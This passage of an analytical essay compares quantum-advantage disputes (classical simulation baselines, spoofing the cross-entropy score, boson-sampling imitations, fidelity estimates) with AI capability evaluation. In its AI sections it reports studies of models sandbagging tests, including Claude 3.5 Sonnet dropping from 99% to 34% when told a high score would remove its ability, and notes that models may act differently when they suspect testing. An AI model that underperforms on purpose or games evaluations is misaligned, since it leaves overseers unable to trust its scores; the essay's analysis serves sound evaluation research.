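The USTC figures come from the team's three announcements, *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021), *Quantum Computational Advantage via 60-Qubit 24-Cycle Random Circuit Sampling* (2021) and *Establishing a New Benchmark in Quantum Computational Advantage with 105-qubit Zuchongzhi 3.0* (2024). Google had an interest in lowering a rival's numbers, but it lowered its own by more. Google had also learned from IBM's reply. Its estimate of 12 years for the 67-qubit experiment assumes that Frontier could use all its disks as memory and ignores the time needed to move the data.

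The last column follows Hangleiter, who also knows of no simulation of Quantinuum's trapped-ion experiments on 56 and 98 qubits. Those experiments are probably harder to simulate because their fidelity is around 10%, and a simulator that has to match that can break only about three links.

The difference between 12 years and 6.4 billion years isn't very informative, since each figure describes the best program its authors knew. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) estimates that Frontier would need two years to sample from a 61-qubit circuit of 32 cycles. It calls this an "algorithm-specific estimate", not a lower bound on the computation needed to match the reported score. It also reports that the team spent up to an hour and a half, on 20 parallel workers, searching for an efficient order in which to combine the network.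 Readers can compare that with the years outsiders spent on Sycamore.

### IBM's 127-qubit experiment

Four years after criticising Google's comparison, IBM had a similar experience. In June 2023 its researchers simulated a grid of interacting magnetic spins on 127 qubits, with 60 layers of two-qubit gates. Brute-force classical simulation was infeasible, and the two standard tensor-network methods they tried failed on the harder circuits.

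Other groups matched the results within two weeks. *Efficient Tensor Network Simulation of IBM's Eagle Kicked Ising Experiment* (Joseph Tindall and colleagues, 2023) used a tensor network with the same layout as IBM's chip, on which no qubit has more than three neighbours, and got more accurate answers than the quantum processor. *Fast classical simulation of evidence for the utility of quantum computing before fault tolerance* (Tomislav Begušić and Garnet Chan, 2023) started from the quantity IBM had measured and traced it backwards through the circuit, dropping small terms along the way.

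IBM had reported averages, such as the magnetisation of the spins, rather than samples from the full distribution, so a classical simulation did not need to reproduce the whole quantum state to match them. Brute force was therefore the wrong comparison, and the standard tensor-network methods did not suit the chip's layout. IBM's narrower claim of "utility" still held, but it did little to show whether anyone needed a quantum computer to get the answer.

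### Why a comparison needs a date

*Scott's Supreme Quantum Supremacy FAQ!* (Aaronson, 2019) defined quantum supremacy by comparison with "any currently known algorithms running on existing classical computers". Both "currently" and "existing" refer to a date, and without one a reader can't tell what a later simulation refutes. The November 2021 simulation used an algorithm that nobody had in 2019, so it doesn't count against the original comparison. IBM's estimate does count against it, because the estimate relied on disks that Summit already had.

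Beliefs about what is mathematically possible need dates too. The exponential time hypothesis, which is about 3-SAT, was disproved in October 2026, and at least one argument that noisy sampling is hard had relied on it. Other arguments don't depend on it. In 2019 Aaronson and his student Sam Gunn showed that anyone who could match Google's score in fewer than about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps could also estimate the output probabilities of random circuits slightly better than by always guessing 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. They assumed that nobody can do this, which is an assumption about random circuits rather than 3-SAT.

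Aaronson qualified his July 2026 verdict on the larger experiments with the words "absent a breakthrough in classical algorithms", and Hangleiter's assessment dates from September, so neither could take the October result into account. As far as the published record shows, no one has used that result to simulate any of these experiments. Still, anyone whose claim rests on general beliefs about hardness should state when they last checked those beliefs.

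### Baselines for uplift

Claims about dangerous AI capabilities also depend on what the model is compared against. In a hypothetical study, 10% of novices complete a laboratory procedure with web search alone, 25% with the best model that anyone can download, 30% with a company's new model, and 60% with a trained virologist on call. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over web search and 5 points over the downloadable model, but it falls 30 points short of the virologist's help. The company could truthfully report any of these three comparisons.

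The right baseline depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release the model should look at the 5 points, because nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public. A government that wants to know whether AI has made attacks easier should look at the 20 points. Comparing the model with experts shows whether it can replace a specialist an attacker would otherwise have to recruit. Comparing it with the company's previous model is useful for tracking progress but is a poor basis for reassurance, as is any baseline without a fixed date.

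These baselines also change as downloadable models improve and search engines add AI answers to their results. A comparison group that had no AI help in 2023 may get it today without asking. Measured uplift can then fall even though an attacker with the new model is as capable as before.

A quantum team looks better against a weak competitor, so critics help by strengthening the classical side. An AI developer that wants to report little uplift has the opposite incentive, to choose a strong baseline. It might use a rival's latest model or give the comparison group unusually good training. Critics should then check whether the baseline is stronger than what attackers really have, and whether too little effort went into the group that uses the new model.

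### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few tests of uplift in a real laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempted tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, in which scientists build a virus from copies of its genetic material. The main measure was the share of participants who completed the core set of tasks.

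About 5.2% of the AI group (four people) did so, against 6.6% of the internet group (five people), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

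The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one, because so few people in either group finished. A rough calculation from the counts puts the effect anywhere between a fall of ten percentage points and a rise of seven, which would double the success rate.

The baseline was sensible for measuring what AI adds to internet access. But the comparison group had no AI models, so the trial does not show what one company's model adds when other companies' models are already available. The trial also does not cover trained biologists or organised teams.

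The trial also can't settle claims about the models of December 2026, which are more than a year newer. Current models may be better at diagnosing a failed experiment, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. But the old result isn't evidence that current models do provide uplift. The researchers put the date in their title, and anyone who cites the trial as showing that "AI" gives novices no help omits that date, which is the most important qualification.

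### Who should build the comparison, and how much effort is enough

Google's team made the first classical comparison itself and overlooked Summit's disk storage. Improvements came from IBM, the developers of the Alibaba simulator, physicists in Beijing and eventually a group that included members of USTC. Most had the relevant expertise, and some worked for direct rivals. Their progress also depended on Google publishing its circuits and strings. A developer should still produce a first comparison, since it knows the task best, but readers should treat that comparison as provisional.

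For claims of low uplift, an outside body should choose the baseline before the trial begins. This could be a government testing institute or a research group that doesn't depend on the developer for money. It would set the date, permitted tools, training and budget for the comparison group, and publish as much of this as is safe. A separate team with no stake in a low result should then prepare the group that uses the model. If the developer did both jobs, it could influence the result through both groups, even without meaning to.

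The two groups should get equal time, money and coaching, except for what is being tested. If one group gets a day's instruction in prompting a model, the other should get a day's instruction in searching the scientific literature. If the baseline is a downloadable model, testers should try as hard to get the best performance from it as from the new model, because otherwise the trial partly measures the testers' skill.

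It is harder to say when to stop improving the comparison. Classical methods improved within days of the Sycamore announcement, again within months, and were still improving more than four years later, so someone who stopped looking after a quiet six months would have stopped too soon. A more practical rule than waiting for improvements to end is to continue until doubling the effort would be unlikely to change the decision, and then to leave a margin anyway. To get that margin, a quantum team can add qubits, and an AI developer can act before measured uplift reaches the level it considers dangerous, for example by tightening safeguards at 5 points if the real concern begins at 10.

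The published result should state how much effort went into each side and when the comparison expires. Six months would be reasonable for a fast-moving capability, with an earlier repeat if a much stronger model or tool appears. Each repeat needs a new comparison group, because the participants, the search engines and people's habits in using them will all have changed. This makes repeats expensive, but a cheaper test that reused the comparison group from 2025 could not separate what the new model adds from the effects of those other changes.

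## Choosing a score that is hard to fake

Researchers arguing over how fast a classical computer could match Sycamore needed to agree on what counted as a match. Google's team used the cross-entropy score. If a program can reach that score without doing the task, its running time proves very little. Researchers call it spoofing when a program gets a high score on a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

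### The cross-entropy score

For a circuit with *n* qubits, the formula is:

> score = 2<sup>*n*</sup> × (average ideal probability of the returned strings) − 1

The ideal probability of a string is the chance that a perfect machine would return it.

Take a two-qubit circuit whose four possible strings have ideal probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. There are three ways someone might produce strings for it:

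| Method | Average ideal probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sample honestly from the ideal distribution | 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365 | 0.46 |
| Guess uniformly | 0.25 | 0 |
| Return the likeliest string every time | 0.5 | 1 |

The cheat in the last row gets more than twice the honest score, although it never outputs three of the four strings. The formula rewards likely strings and doesn't penalize leaving out unlikely ones.

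An honest sampler scores only 0.46 here because the circuit is so small. In a large random circuit, the probabilities follow a roughly exponential distribution, and honest sampling scores about 1. Cheating can raise the score even more at that size. The checker would notice a single string repeated a million times, so the cheat has to return a million different strings. Someone who knew all the ideal probabilities of a 53-qubit circuit and returned the million likeliest strings would score roughly 23. A score far above 1 would reveal the cheating, but Google reported only 0.002, so a cheat could far exceed Google's score while staying below 1.

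Experimenters use the score anyway because they can estimate it from a modest number of strings. The statistical error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of strings, however many qubits there are. Google's team collected about seven million strings from each of ten circuits. That gives an error of about 0.0004 per circuit, small enough to distinguish a score of 0.0022 from zero. Calculating the ideal probabilities, however, takes a lot of computation.

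### Cutting the circuit into pieces

In practice, a spoofer doesn't have the ideal probabilities, so it needs an approximation that takes little compute. *Limitations of Linear Cross-Entropy as a Measure for Quantum Advantage* (Gao, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2024) presents one that exploits a difference between the score and fidelity.

Suppose a machine consists of two unconnected halves, each with a fidelity of 0.01 and a score of 0.01. Fidelities multiply, so the whole machine has a fidelity of 0.0001. But scores roughly add. The formula gives the whole machine a score of 1.01 × 1.01 − 1, or about 0.02, which is 200 times its fidelity.

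The spoofing program works as follows:

1. Remove or alter the gates that cross a chosen boundary, so that the circuit falls into separate pieces.
2. Simulate each piece, which is much cheaper than simulating the whole circuit.
3. Return the strings that are likeliest according to the simulation.

A quantum computer can't do the last step, because it only draws samples and never has a list of their probabilities. The program also benefits because its errors all lie along the cut, instead of occurring all over the circuit as they do in a real processor, and the parts of the circuit far from the cut are mostly right.

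On one graphics processor, the program took about a second to reach 8% of the score of Google's 2019 experiment, and 50 seconds to reach 12.3%. It reached 12% of the score of USTC's 56-qubit experiment in about a second. For the 60-qubit experiment, it reached 2% in a second and 5% in four. Gao and colleagues ran these tests on circuits modelled on the real ones, with slightly different single-qubit gates.

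None of these results refutes the claims, since the program's score was at least eight times too low. The trend is more worrying for the experimenters, because if a team adds qubits without improving its gates, the quantum processor's score falls while the program's score generally rises. For qubits in a single line, Gao and colleagues found a fast program that beats any device with a fixed error rate once there are enough qubits.

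The work also weakened Aaronson and Gunn's argument that matching Google's score is hard. That argument relies on an assumption about estimating output probabilities, which Gao and colleagues refuted for circuits whose single-qubit gates are fully random. Google chose its gates from a short list, which made the spoofing program less effective. The assumption could therefore still hold for Google's circuits, but it is harder to believe than it was in 2019.

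### When the score tracks fidelity

A high score is still good evidence of fidelity if the device actually runs the circuit and its noise is low enough. Ware, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *A sharp phase transition in linear cross-entropy benchmarking*, found that the score and the fidelity suddenly stop agreeing when the average number of errors per cycle across the whole chip passes a critical value. Below that value, both fall together as the circuit gets deeper. Above it, the fidelity keeps falling at a rate set by the noise, while the score falls more slowly, at a rate that no longer depends on the noise.

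Google's researchers demonstrated the effect in *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling* by deliberately adding errors to small circuits. In the simplest version, they split a row of qubits into two halves and joined them with a single gate every *T* cycles. If *F* is the fidelity per cycle, then after *d* cycles:

> score ≈ *F*<sup>*d*</sup> + 2 × (1/4)<sup>*d*/*T*</sup> × *F*<sup>*d*/2</sup>

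The *F*<sup>*d*</sup> term is the fidelity of the whole circuit. The other term comes from signal that survives in one half after errors have scrambled the other half. For example, in a 48-cycle circuit with a gate joining the halves every 12 cycles, 0.1 errors per cycle gives a fidelity of about 0.008 and a score of about 0.009, so the score is a good estimate of the fidelity. At 0.5 errors per cycle, both numbers are tiny, but the score is more than a thousand times the fidelity. The changeover for this circuit is at about 0.23 errors per cycle.

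Real chips have a two-dimensional layout with many more connections, which raises the critical value. Google's team estimated it to be at least 0.47 errors per cycle, or roughly one error on the chip every two cycles. This allows an error rate of about 0.9% per qubit per cycle on 53 qubits, and about 0.7% on 70 qubits. Larger chips therefore need lower error rates per qubit to keep the score meaningful.

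The noise in Google's 67- and 70-qubit experiments was well below the critical value. According to Hangleiter, Google's 2019 experiment was just at that value, USTC's processors were about as noisy as Google's, and Quantinuum's trapped ions were much less noisy. These comparisons assume that errors are local and don't depend much on the circuit, and the teams devoted much of their supplementary material to testing this assumption.

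An error rate below the critical value doesn't rule out spoofing. In Google's two-half example with *T* = 12, the score tracks fidelity up to about 0.23 errors per cycle, but over many cycles a program that omits the gates joining the halves beats any device with more than about 0.12 errors per cycle. A spoofer can put its errors where they lower the score least, which a real device can't do.

It isn't clear how far spoofers' scores fall below those of the large experiments. Hangleiter compares how fast the scores decay. At a rate of 0.4, a score shrinks by a factor of *e*<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 1.5, every cycle. He gives a rate of 0.2 to 0.4 for the experiments and 0.4 to 0.5 for the spoofing program by Gao and colleagues. Over the 24 cycles of Google's 70-qubit circuit, his range for the spoofer implies a score between 0.000006 and 0.00007, compared with about 0.002 for the experiment.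 Google estimated in its paper that a spoofer's signal would decay at a rate of 1.95, which is too fast for a spoofer to come close to the experiment's score.

Part of the difference may come from the gates. Google's team made its estimate on circuits without the gates that make classical simulation hard, and argued that leaving them out does not change the average score. It also found that a spoofer's signal fades faster with the small set of gates used in its experiment than with other choices, and Gao and colleagues tested slightly different gates. Until someone settles this, it is safer to assume the slower decay, because that means assuming a stronger spoofer. The experiments are ahead even under that assumption, but a better spoofer would shrink their lead.

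### The imitation of Jiuzhang

In *A game of quantum advantage*, Stilck França and Garcia-Patron describe disputes like this as a game. Bob claims that his quantum device does something no classical computer can. Alice, a sceptic, proposes a simple classical process that might have produced the same data. Bob must then find a test that distinguishes his data from hers, and Alice can reply with a better imitation. The first player who cannot respond loses. For random circuits, Stilck França and Garcia-Patron proved that Bob cannot win using tests that are quick to compute, because a quick test that exposed every imitation would also give Alice an efficient way to simulate his device.

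USTC and Google played a similar game over boson sampling. In USTC's version of boson sampling, specially prepared pulses of light pass through a network of beam splitters, and detectors at the outputs either click or don't. The task is to produce click patterns with the right probabilities. USTC's Jiuzhang machine, announced in December 2020, had 50 inputs and 100 outputs, and its successor the following year had 144 outputs. The team compared its data with three imitations: uniformly random patterns, light whose photons do not interfere, and thermal light, which resembles the light from a hot object. The experimental data was closer to the ideal distribution than any of the imitations.

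Google researchers Villalonga, Niu and colleagues proposed a better imitation in *Efficient approximation of experimental Gaussian boson sampling* (2021). They explain that it is easy to calculate how often each output should click and how often each pair should click together. They wrote programs that generate patterns with approximately those frequencies, and made no attempt to get larger groups right. One program could produce millions of patterns a minute on a single workstation.

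Villalonga and colleagues compared randomly chosen groups of up to 14 outputs, because measuring the distance from the ideal distribution over all 144 would have taken too much computation and far too many samples. On these groups, the imitation was closer to the ideal than the experiment was. *Simulating Gaussian boson sampling quantum computers* (2023), a review, notes that a cruder imitation, which matched only the frequencies of single outputs, was always further from the ideal than the experiment. Matching pairs of outputs as well was enough to reverse the result.

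USTC replied that the imitation left out the hard part, which was reproducing correlations among many outputs. Chao-Yang Lu of USTC predicted that the experiment would overtake the imitation if someone could compare all 144 outputs, because the experiment did reproduce those correlations. Aaronson described the exchange in an October 2021 blog post, *Gaussian BosonSampling, higher-order correlations, and spoofing*. Google's paper supports the claim about correlations. The experiment's data contained the right kind of correlation in groups of up to six outputs, the largest the researchers checked, while the imitation's correlations faded quickly beyond the group size it was built to match.

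Aaronson at first agreed with Lu but changed his mind after a long call with the Google team. Correlations shrink exponentially as the group of outputs gets larger, so correlations among many outputs add little to the total distance. The experiment had these correlations, but its results were less precise for single outputs and pairs, which contribute more to the distance. A program can therefore be closer than the experiment to the ideal distribution overall while missing the correlations that make boson sampling hard.

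The two sides used different scores, and each was right about its own. USTC could have avoided some of the dispute by naming one deciding score before the experiment, although it is not obvious which one. When the 2023 review appeared, it was still unclear whether the cross-entropy score is useful for boson sampling. Hangleiter says he bases his case for quantum advantage on random circuits partly because boson sampling lacks a single clear benchmark.

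Google's trick also fails on random circuits. When measured, any small group of qubits in a deep random circuit behaves almost exactly like a set of fair coins, so a program that matched only the single-qubit and pair frequencies would be guessing uniformly and would score 0. This is a strength of the random-circuit task, though Google had an interest in pointing it out.

### Most of the photons were classical

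Two years later, *Classical algorithm for simulating experimental Gaussian boson sampling* (Oh, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave a more thorough reply to the boson sampling claims. Its method builds on the fact that the machines lost about half to three quarters of their light. It divides the remaining light into a small quantum part and a random classical part. The program simulates the quantum part with a tensor network, then adds the classical part separately at each output, which takes little computation.

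In one series of runs on the 144-output Jiuzhang, USTC turned up the input light to its highest setting. The average output rose from 6 photons per run to about 140, but the quantum part grew only from 1.6 photons to about 5. The usual estimates of how hard an experiment is to simulate on a classical computer rose with the total number of photons, so the teams were improving a number that had little to do with the actual difficulty.

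For the most demanding experiment, the program needed about 10 minutes to set up and 62 minutes to produce ten million samples. It beat the experiments on the benchmarks that the teams had used as evidence of quantum advantage. LaRose lists all the boson sampling claims up to 2023, including one by the Canadian company Xanadu, as weakly refuted. By September 2026, Hangleiter knew of only one boson sampling experiment that nobody had simulated, and it was very recent.

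Oh and colleagues still could not measure the distance from the ideal distribution over all outputs, so they describe their result as evidence that the program samples better than the experiments did. That seems fair. But a team that claimed an advantage based on certain benchmarks can't easily dismiss a program that does better on all of them.

### Trusting nature and distrusting a vendor

How much spoofing matters depends on whether the vendor might cheat. Hangleiter describes a physicist, who assumes that no one has set up the device to deceive, and a cryptographer, who suspects the vendor. If the noise measurements match the expected pattern and the score matches the prediction, the simplest explanation for the physicist is that the device prepared roughly the right state.

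A customer with remote access sees only the output strings. A dishonest vendor could run a spoofing program on an ordinary computer and send the results. Data about gate errors wouldn't help the customer, because the vendor supplies that data too. Gao and colleagues likewise distinguish a "benign" setting from an "adversarial" one, and conclude that the score is useful in the benign setting but can't certify a black box.

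Hangleiter thinks the experiments have met the physicist's standard. He compares them to the Bell tests of the 1980s, which showed that measurements on separated particles agree more often than any local classical theory allows. Those tests had loopholes, but only contrived explanations could exploit them, and later experiments closed them. For the cryptographer, he conjectures that efficient spoofers can never do better than some fixed decay rate and that quantum processors with low enough noise will beat it. He thinks the latest experiments may already beat it, but he also calls verification the biggest weakness of these experiments.

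His argument is convincing on whether quantum advantage is physically possible, but it would be a poor basis for buying a quantum computer. Because evidence can be good enough for one purpose but not another, a score should come with a statement of whom its users have to trust.

A regulator reading an AI company's system card is in the customer's position, since the company chose the test, ran it and wrote the summary. The company's own safety team is closer to the physicist's position. But a language model may behave differently if its instructions look like a test, whereas a quantum processor's errors don't depend on why someone is running a circuit.

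### AI scores that are too high

Test questions often leak into training data, and a model that has seen the answers can score well without being able to solve the problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by writing new problems in the style of a popular public test. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, while many of the strongest models of the time showed little sign of inflated scores.

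A model can also succeed through a shortcut. In a hacking exercise, it might find the answer in a file that the testers forgot to remove, without breaking into anything. Testers have to read the record of what the model did before they count this as a success. A shortcut should count if it uses a weakness that real networks also have, even if the testers didn't mean to include it, because a real attacker could use it too.

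Inflated scores resemble quantum spoofing, and they mostly undermine claims that a model has a capability. They benefit a company that wants to impress customers. When the capability is dangerous, they can lead to unnecessary restrictions, which have drawbacks but are usually safer than failing to detect the capability.

### AI scores that are too low

A low score can have at least three causes besides a lack of ability. The testers may have elicited the model's abilities poorly, the developer may have deliberately made a weak effort, or the model may have held back because of its training, its instructions or something it inferred about the consequences of a high score.

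There is experimental evidence that models can hold back on tests. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave models arithmetic questions along with information suggesting that a high score would lead the developer to remove the models' arithmetic ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. Testers therefore can't assume that a model's score always reflects its full ability. The researchers designed the situation to provoke underperformance, so the result doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary capability tests, and the model is now old.

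Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, had one team train several models, some of them to underperform deliberately. A second team could not reliably identify those models. Some of them imitated a weaker model well enough that their answers did not reveal the underperformance.

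The tests may also be easy to recognise. A model may consider that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, just as people often behave normally when they know someone is watching.

If a model suspects a test in nearly every run, it is hard to find out whether suspicion changes its behaviour, because there are few runs without suspicion to compare with the rest. If a model were suspicious in 95% of runs, for example, a thousand runs would contain only about 50 without suspicion, and those would probably differ in other ways, such as being shorter or more ordinary. A tester who relies on the model's written reasoning would also miss any suspicion that the model didn't write down.

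### Countermeasures with a quantum precedent

Quantum teams draw their circuits at random, so nobody can memorise the answers in advance. AI testers can do something similar by writing new questions after a model's training and keeping them private, but this takes much more work. A computer can generate a thousand random circuits of about equal difficulty in moments, while a good virology question takes an expert time to write. A new set of questions may also be easier or harder than the old one.

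AI testers can also adopt USTC's practice of comparing its data with known imitations. Before relying on a multiple-choice test, a tester could give a model the answer options without the questions. If it gets 45% right when chance would give 25%, the test partly measures skill at spotting the odd answer out. Testers should also ask outsiders to suggest ways of cheating that the testers haven't considered, since the imitation that hurt USTC's claim was not one USTC had checked.

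Google's researchers added known errors to their circuits to find out when the score stopped being reliable. Taylor and colleagues did much the same with AI, training models to underperform and checking whether testers would notice. Every important capability test could include such a check. If testers can't detect a deliberately weakened model, they should be slow to treat a low score from an unknown model as reassuring. Detecting the weakened model is weaker evidence that low scores can be trusted, because a model that holds back for its own reasons might do it differently.

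In a recent quantum experiment, the team chose the measurement only after preparing the state. A developer could similarly fix the exact version of its model before outside testers choose the tasks. This would stop the developer from tuning the model to the test, but the model could still recognise the test.

### Countermeasures without one

No quantum team has had to deal with a processor that performed below its ability, so AI testers have had to find their own methods for this. The most promising is probably to train the model briefly on the task. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the underperforming models to full performance. It sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming, so it could not reliably tell the two groups apart.

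That flaw matters less for a claim that a model lacks an ability. A government that wants to know whether a model could help with an attack needs a good estimate of the most it can do, whether or not any of that ability was hidden. The score after training is the relevant one if the model's weights are public, because attackers can then train it too. If attackers can use the model only through the company's website, that score may overstate the danger.

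Training also requires someone who can supply a correct demonstration. This is easy for arithmetic but harder for a task beyond the testers' own ability. For some weapons-related tasks, nobody should produce a demonstration, so testers would have to train on a harmless substitute and hope that the effect carries over.

Testers can also make a test look more like ordinary use, for example by basing it on real tasks with all their irrelevant detail. This should help when testing coding or office work. It will probably help less with dangerous capabilities, because a request for help with a pathogen is unusual wherever it appears and is therefore good evidence of a test.

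When none of this settles the matter, testers can treat high and low scores differently. If a model suspects a test, completing a difficult attack without a shortcut still counts as a success, but failing is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability. OpenAI's plan to fall back on a conservative upper bound follows this logic. However, a developer may then restrict a model that really was incapable, and the bound itself estimates something nobody has measured.

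## Estimating performance where it cannot be measured directly

Nobody can compute the ideal probabilities needed to score the largest random circuits, so the scores of about 0.002 that teams reported for their hardest circuits were estimates.

When a quantum experiment is noisy, a classical computer can simulate it while skipping most of the calculation. But verifying the experiment requires the same exact probabilities however noisy the output strings are. Hangleiter therefore expects that low-fidelity experiments will most likely always be easier to simulate than to verify.

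### Ways around the calculation

The simplest method is to run circuits small enough for an ordinary computer to score, then extrapolate the trend to the full size. If gates fail independently, fidelity falls exponentially with the number of gates, so a team that has measured its gate errors can predict the curve and check whether the small circuits follow it.

Experimenters can also make a large circuit easy to simulate by leaving out the gates that cross certain boundaries. A 61-qubit chip then behaves like three separate machines of about 20 qubits, and a laptop can score each one. Each score estimates that piece's fidelity, and multiplying the three gives an estimate for the whole chip. If each piece scored 0.13, the estimate would be about 0.0022.

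Another method needs almost no classical calculation. The team runs a circuit forwards and then backwards, undoing each gate in turn, and counts how often the qubits return to their starting values. On a perfect machine, they always would. If they return 4% of the time and the two halves are equally noisy, the fidelity at the turning point is about 20%, because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Quantinuum used this method in its trapped-ion experiments.

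*Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* used both kinds of altered circuit. Forwards-and-backwards circuits of 4 to 40 cycles followed an exponential curve, with each cycle multiplying fidelity by 0.872. Circuits cut into three or four pieces, at 20 to 40 cycles, agreed with that curve. The researchers then drew a million strings from a full circuit of 36 cycles, where the curve gives a score of about 0.0023. They alternated between the kinds of circuit during the experiment so that any drift in the chip's calibration would affect them all alike. They did not calculate the score of the million strings, so the figure of 0.0023 comes from the other circuits.

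### When the routes agree

Hangleiter calls estimates like this a "proxy of a proxy". The teams want to know the fidelity, but they use the score as a substitute and estimate that score from easier circuits. He trusts the results because different ways of making the estimate agree. For that agreement to be a coincidence, something conspiratorial would have to happen just as the team moved to the hard circuit, whichever easier circuits it started from.

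IBM was less satisfied when it announced its own results in July 2026, arguing that extrapolating from smaller or simpler circuits does not fully validate the hard computation because noise may affect it differently. The 61-qubit estimate, made on an IBM processor two months later, still relied on simpler circuits.

I think IBM's objection has some force, because agreement can expose only those errors that affect the routes differently.

 

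*Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) lists what each method assumes. Cross-entropy estimates need noise that is weak, similar across the chip and independent from one moment to the next. Forwards-and-backwards tests need noise that has no memory and does not depend on which gates the circuit contains. Noise that violates both sets of assumptions could bias both estimates in the same direction.

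Researchers have checked one of these estimates directly. Google's team estimated its 2019 score from easier circuits, and better simulation methods later let others calculate the score from the published strings. According to Hangleiter, the result agreed with the estimate within its error bars. One success on the smallest of these experiments can't establish that the method works at 70 or 83 qubits, but the test was fair because Google had published its estimate years before anyone could do the calculation.

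Google's other major estimate in 2019, of the classical running time, was far too high. The team estimated the score by extrapolating from measurements of its chip, using an error model it had tested. But the running-time estimate assumed that nobody had a better algorithm, and no measurement of the chip could test that.

### How many strings a small score needs

Even a checker who could compute every probability would need many strings. For the statistical error, about 1/√*N* for *N* strings, to be as small as a score of 0.002:

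> *N* = 1 / 0.002² = 250,000

With 250,000 strings, the score is only one standard error above zero, and uniform random guessing would score at least as high about one time in six. Reaching five standard errors, the usual standard for a discovery in particle physics, requires 5² = 25 times as many strings, or 6.25 million. With the million strings from the 61-qubit circuit, a score of 0.0023 would be only 2.3 standard errors above zero, so most of the evidence for that score has to come from the curve.

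A better machine needs far fewer strings. At a fidelity of 0.35, about 200 would be enough for five standard errors.

### A lower bound on fidelity

Martiel and colleagues, from IBM, the University of Chicago and other institutions, reached fidelities of that size in one of the three papers that IBM promoted in July 2026. They began with Clifford gates, a restricted set that can entangle many qubits but that ordinary computers can simulate efficiently. They then added T gates, which are outside that set and make most simulation methods much slower. The procedure has four steps:

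1. Build a random circuit from Clifford gates, with extra qubits that check for errors. Discard every run in which a check detects one.
2. Measure the fidelity of this easy circuit. Its ideal output state has a long list of properties that measurements should always confirm, and testing a random selection of them gives an estimate of the fidelity. The team tested 80 properties, with 250,000 runs for each.
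3. Add T gates only in places where they do not disturb the checks. On IBM's processor, software carries out a T gate by adjusting later control pulses, so the gate should add no noise.
4. Subtract the most fidelity that the T gates could have cost.

The fourth step is possible because the checks catch the same errors with or without the T gates. Some errors the checks miss have no effect on the easy circuit's output but can affect the output when the T gates are present. The team estimated from simulations that this could lower the fidelity by at most about 0.01.

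In the first version of the experiment, with 70 qubits and 468 T gates, the team reported a fidelity of at least 0.284 at 95% confidence. The revised version has 64 qubits in a ring and 314 T gates. The easy circuit's fidelity was 0.38. After allowing for the T gates and statistical error, the team estimated that the hard circuit's fidelity was at least 0.349. About one run in 2,600 passed the checks, which left 1,389 strings from 14.5 minutes of running.

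The team is still inferring performance on a hard circuit from an easy one, but it can now identify which errors might behave differently in the two circuits and limit their effect. The bound depends on the T gates adding no noise, on the noise being the same in both circuits, and on errors acting like random flips, which the team encouraged by randomising the gates. To test these assumptions, the team compared how often runs passed the checks with and without T gates, and found no significant difference. It also ran circuits with 5 and 75 T gates, few enough that the fidelity could be estimated in other ways, and the results supported the bound. A customer who received only the strings could not repeat most of these tests.

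Manabe and colleagues provided another check by simulating the first version. From the exact probabilities of its 2,051 strings, they calculated a score of 0.350, with a 95% range of 0.298 to 0.403. The score is in logarithmic form, and treating it as a fidelity requires the usual assumptions about noise, but it is compatible with the bound of 0.284. IBM's press release had said that leading classical methods would need "infeasible amounts of time" for the task. The simulation undermined that claim but supported the one about how well the processor had performed.

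### Two results without a bound on the hardest case

The other two papers estimate physical quantities, such as the average magnetisation of a group of spins, instead of sampling strings. *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation* (Leviatan, Watad and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of a magnet under a repeating cycle of pulses, using 51 and 74 qubits. The team included researchers from the software company Qedma, the Japanese research institute RIKEN and the company BlueQubit. They found that the magnetisation kept oscillating with a period of about four cycles.

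The team corrected for noise in two ways. The first method uses a measured model of the chip's errors to cancel them on average, and it is unbiased if the model is right. It needs more runs as the circuit gets deeper, so the team could use it only up to cycle 16. To reach cycle 30, the team amplified the noise, measured how the answer changed and extrapolated back to zero noise, which can introduce bias.

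The two methods agreed where they overlapped, and the unbiased one matched reliable classical calculations up to about cycle 11. Quantinuum's trapped-ion machines reproduced the 51-qubit results within statistical error at a few selected cycles. This is good evidence against a fault specific to IBM's chip, because the two kinds of hardware have different noise. Two classical calculations on 12,888 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer, which used different approximations, began to disagree after about seven cycles.

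The paper also extrapolates to larger systems. Exact simulations of 21, 28 and 35 qubits could not establish whether the oscillation would survive in a very large system. When Leviatan and colleagues added their 51- and 74-qubit results, the fitted strength of the oscillation in that limit was 0.0096, with a 68% range of 0.0081 to 0.011. But this estimate comes from fitting a curve with three adjustable numbers to five points, and the range is reliable only if the team chose the right kind of curve.

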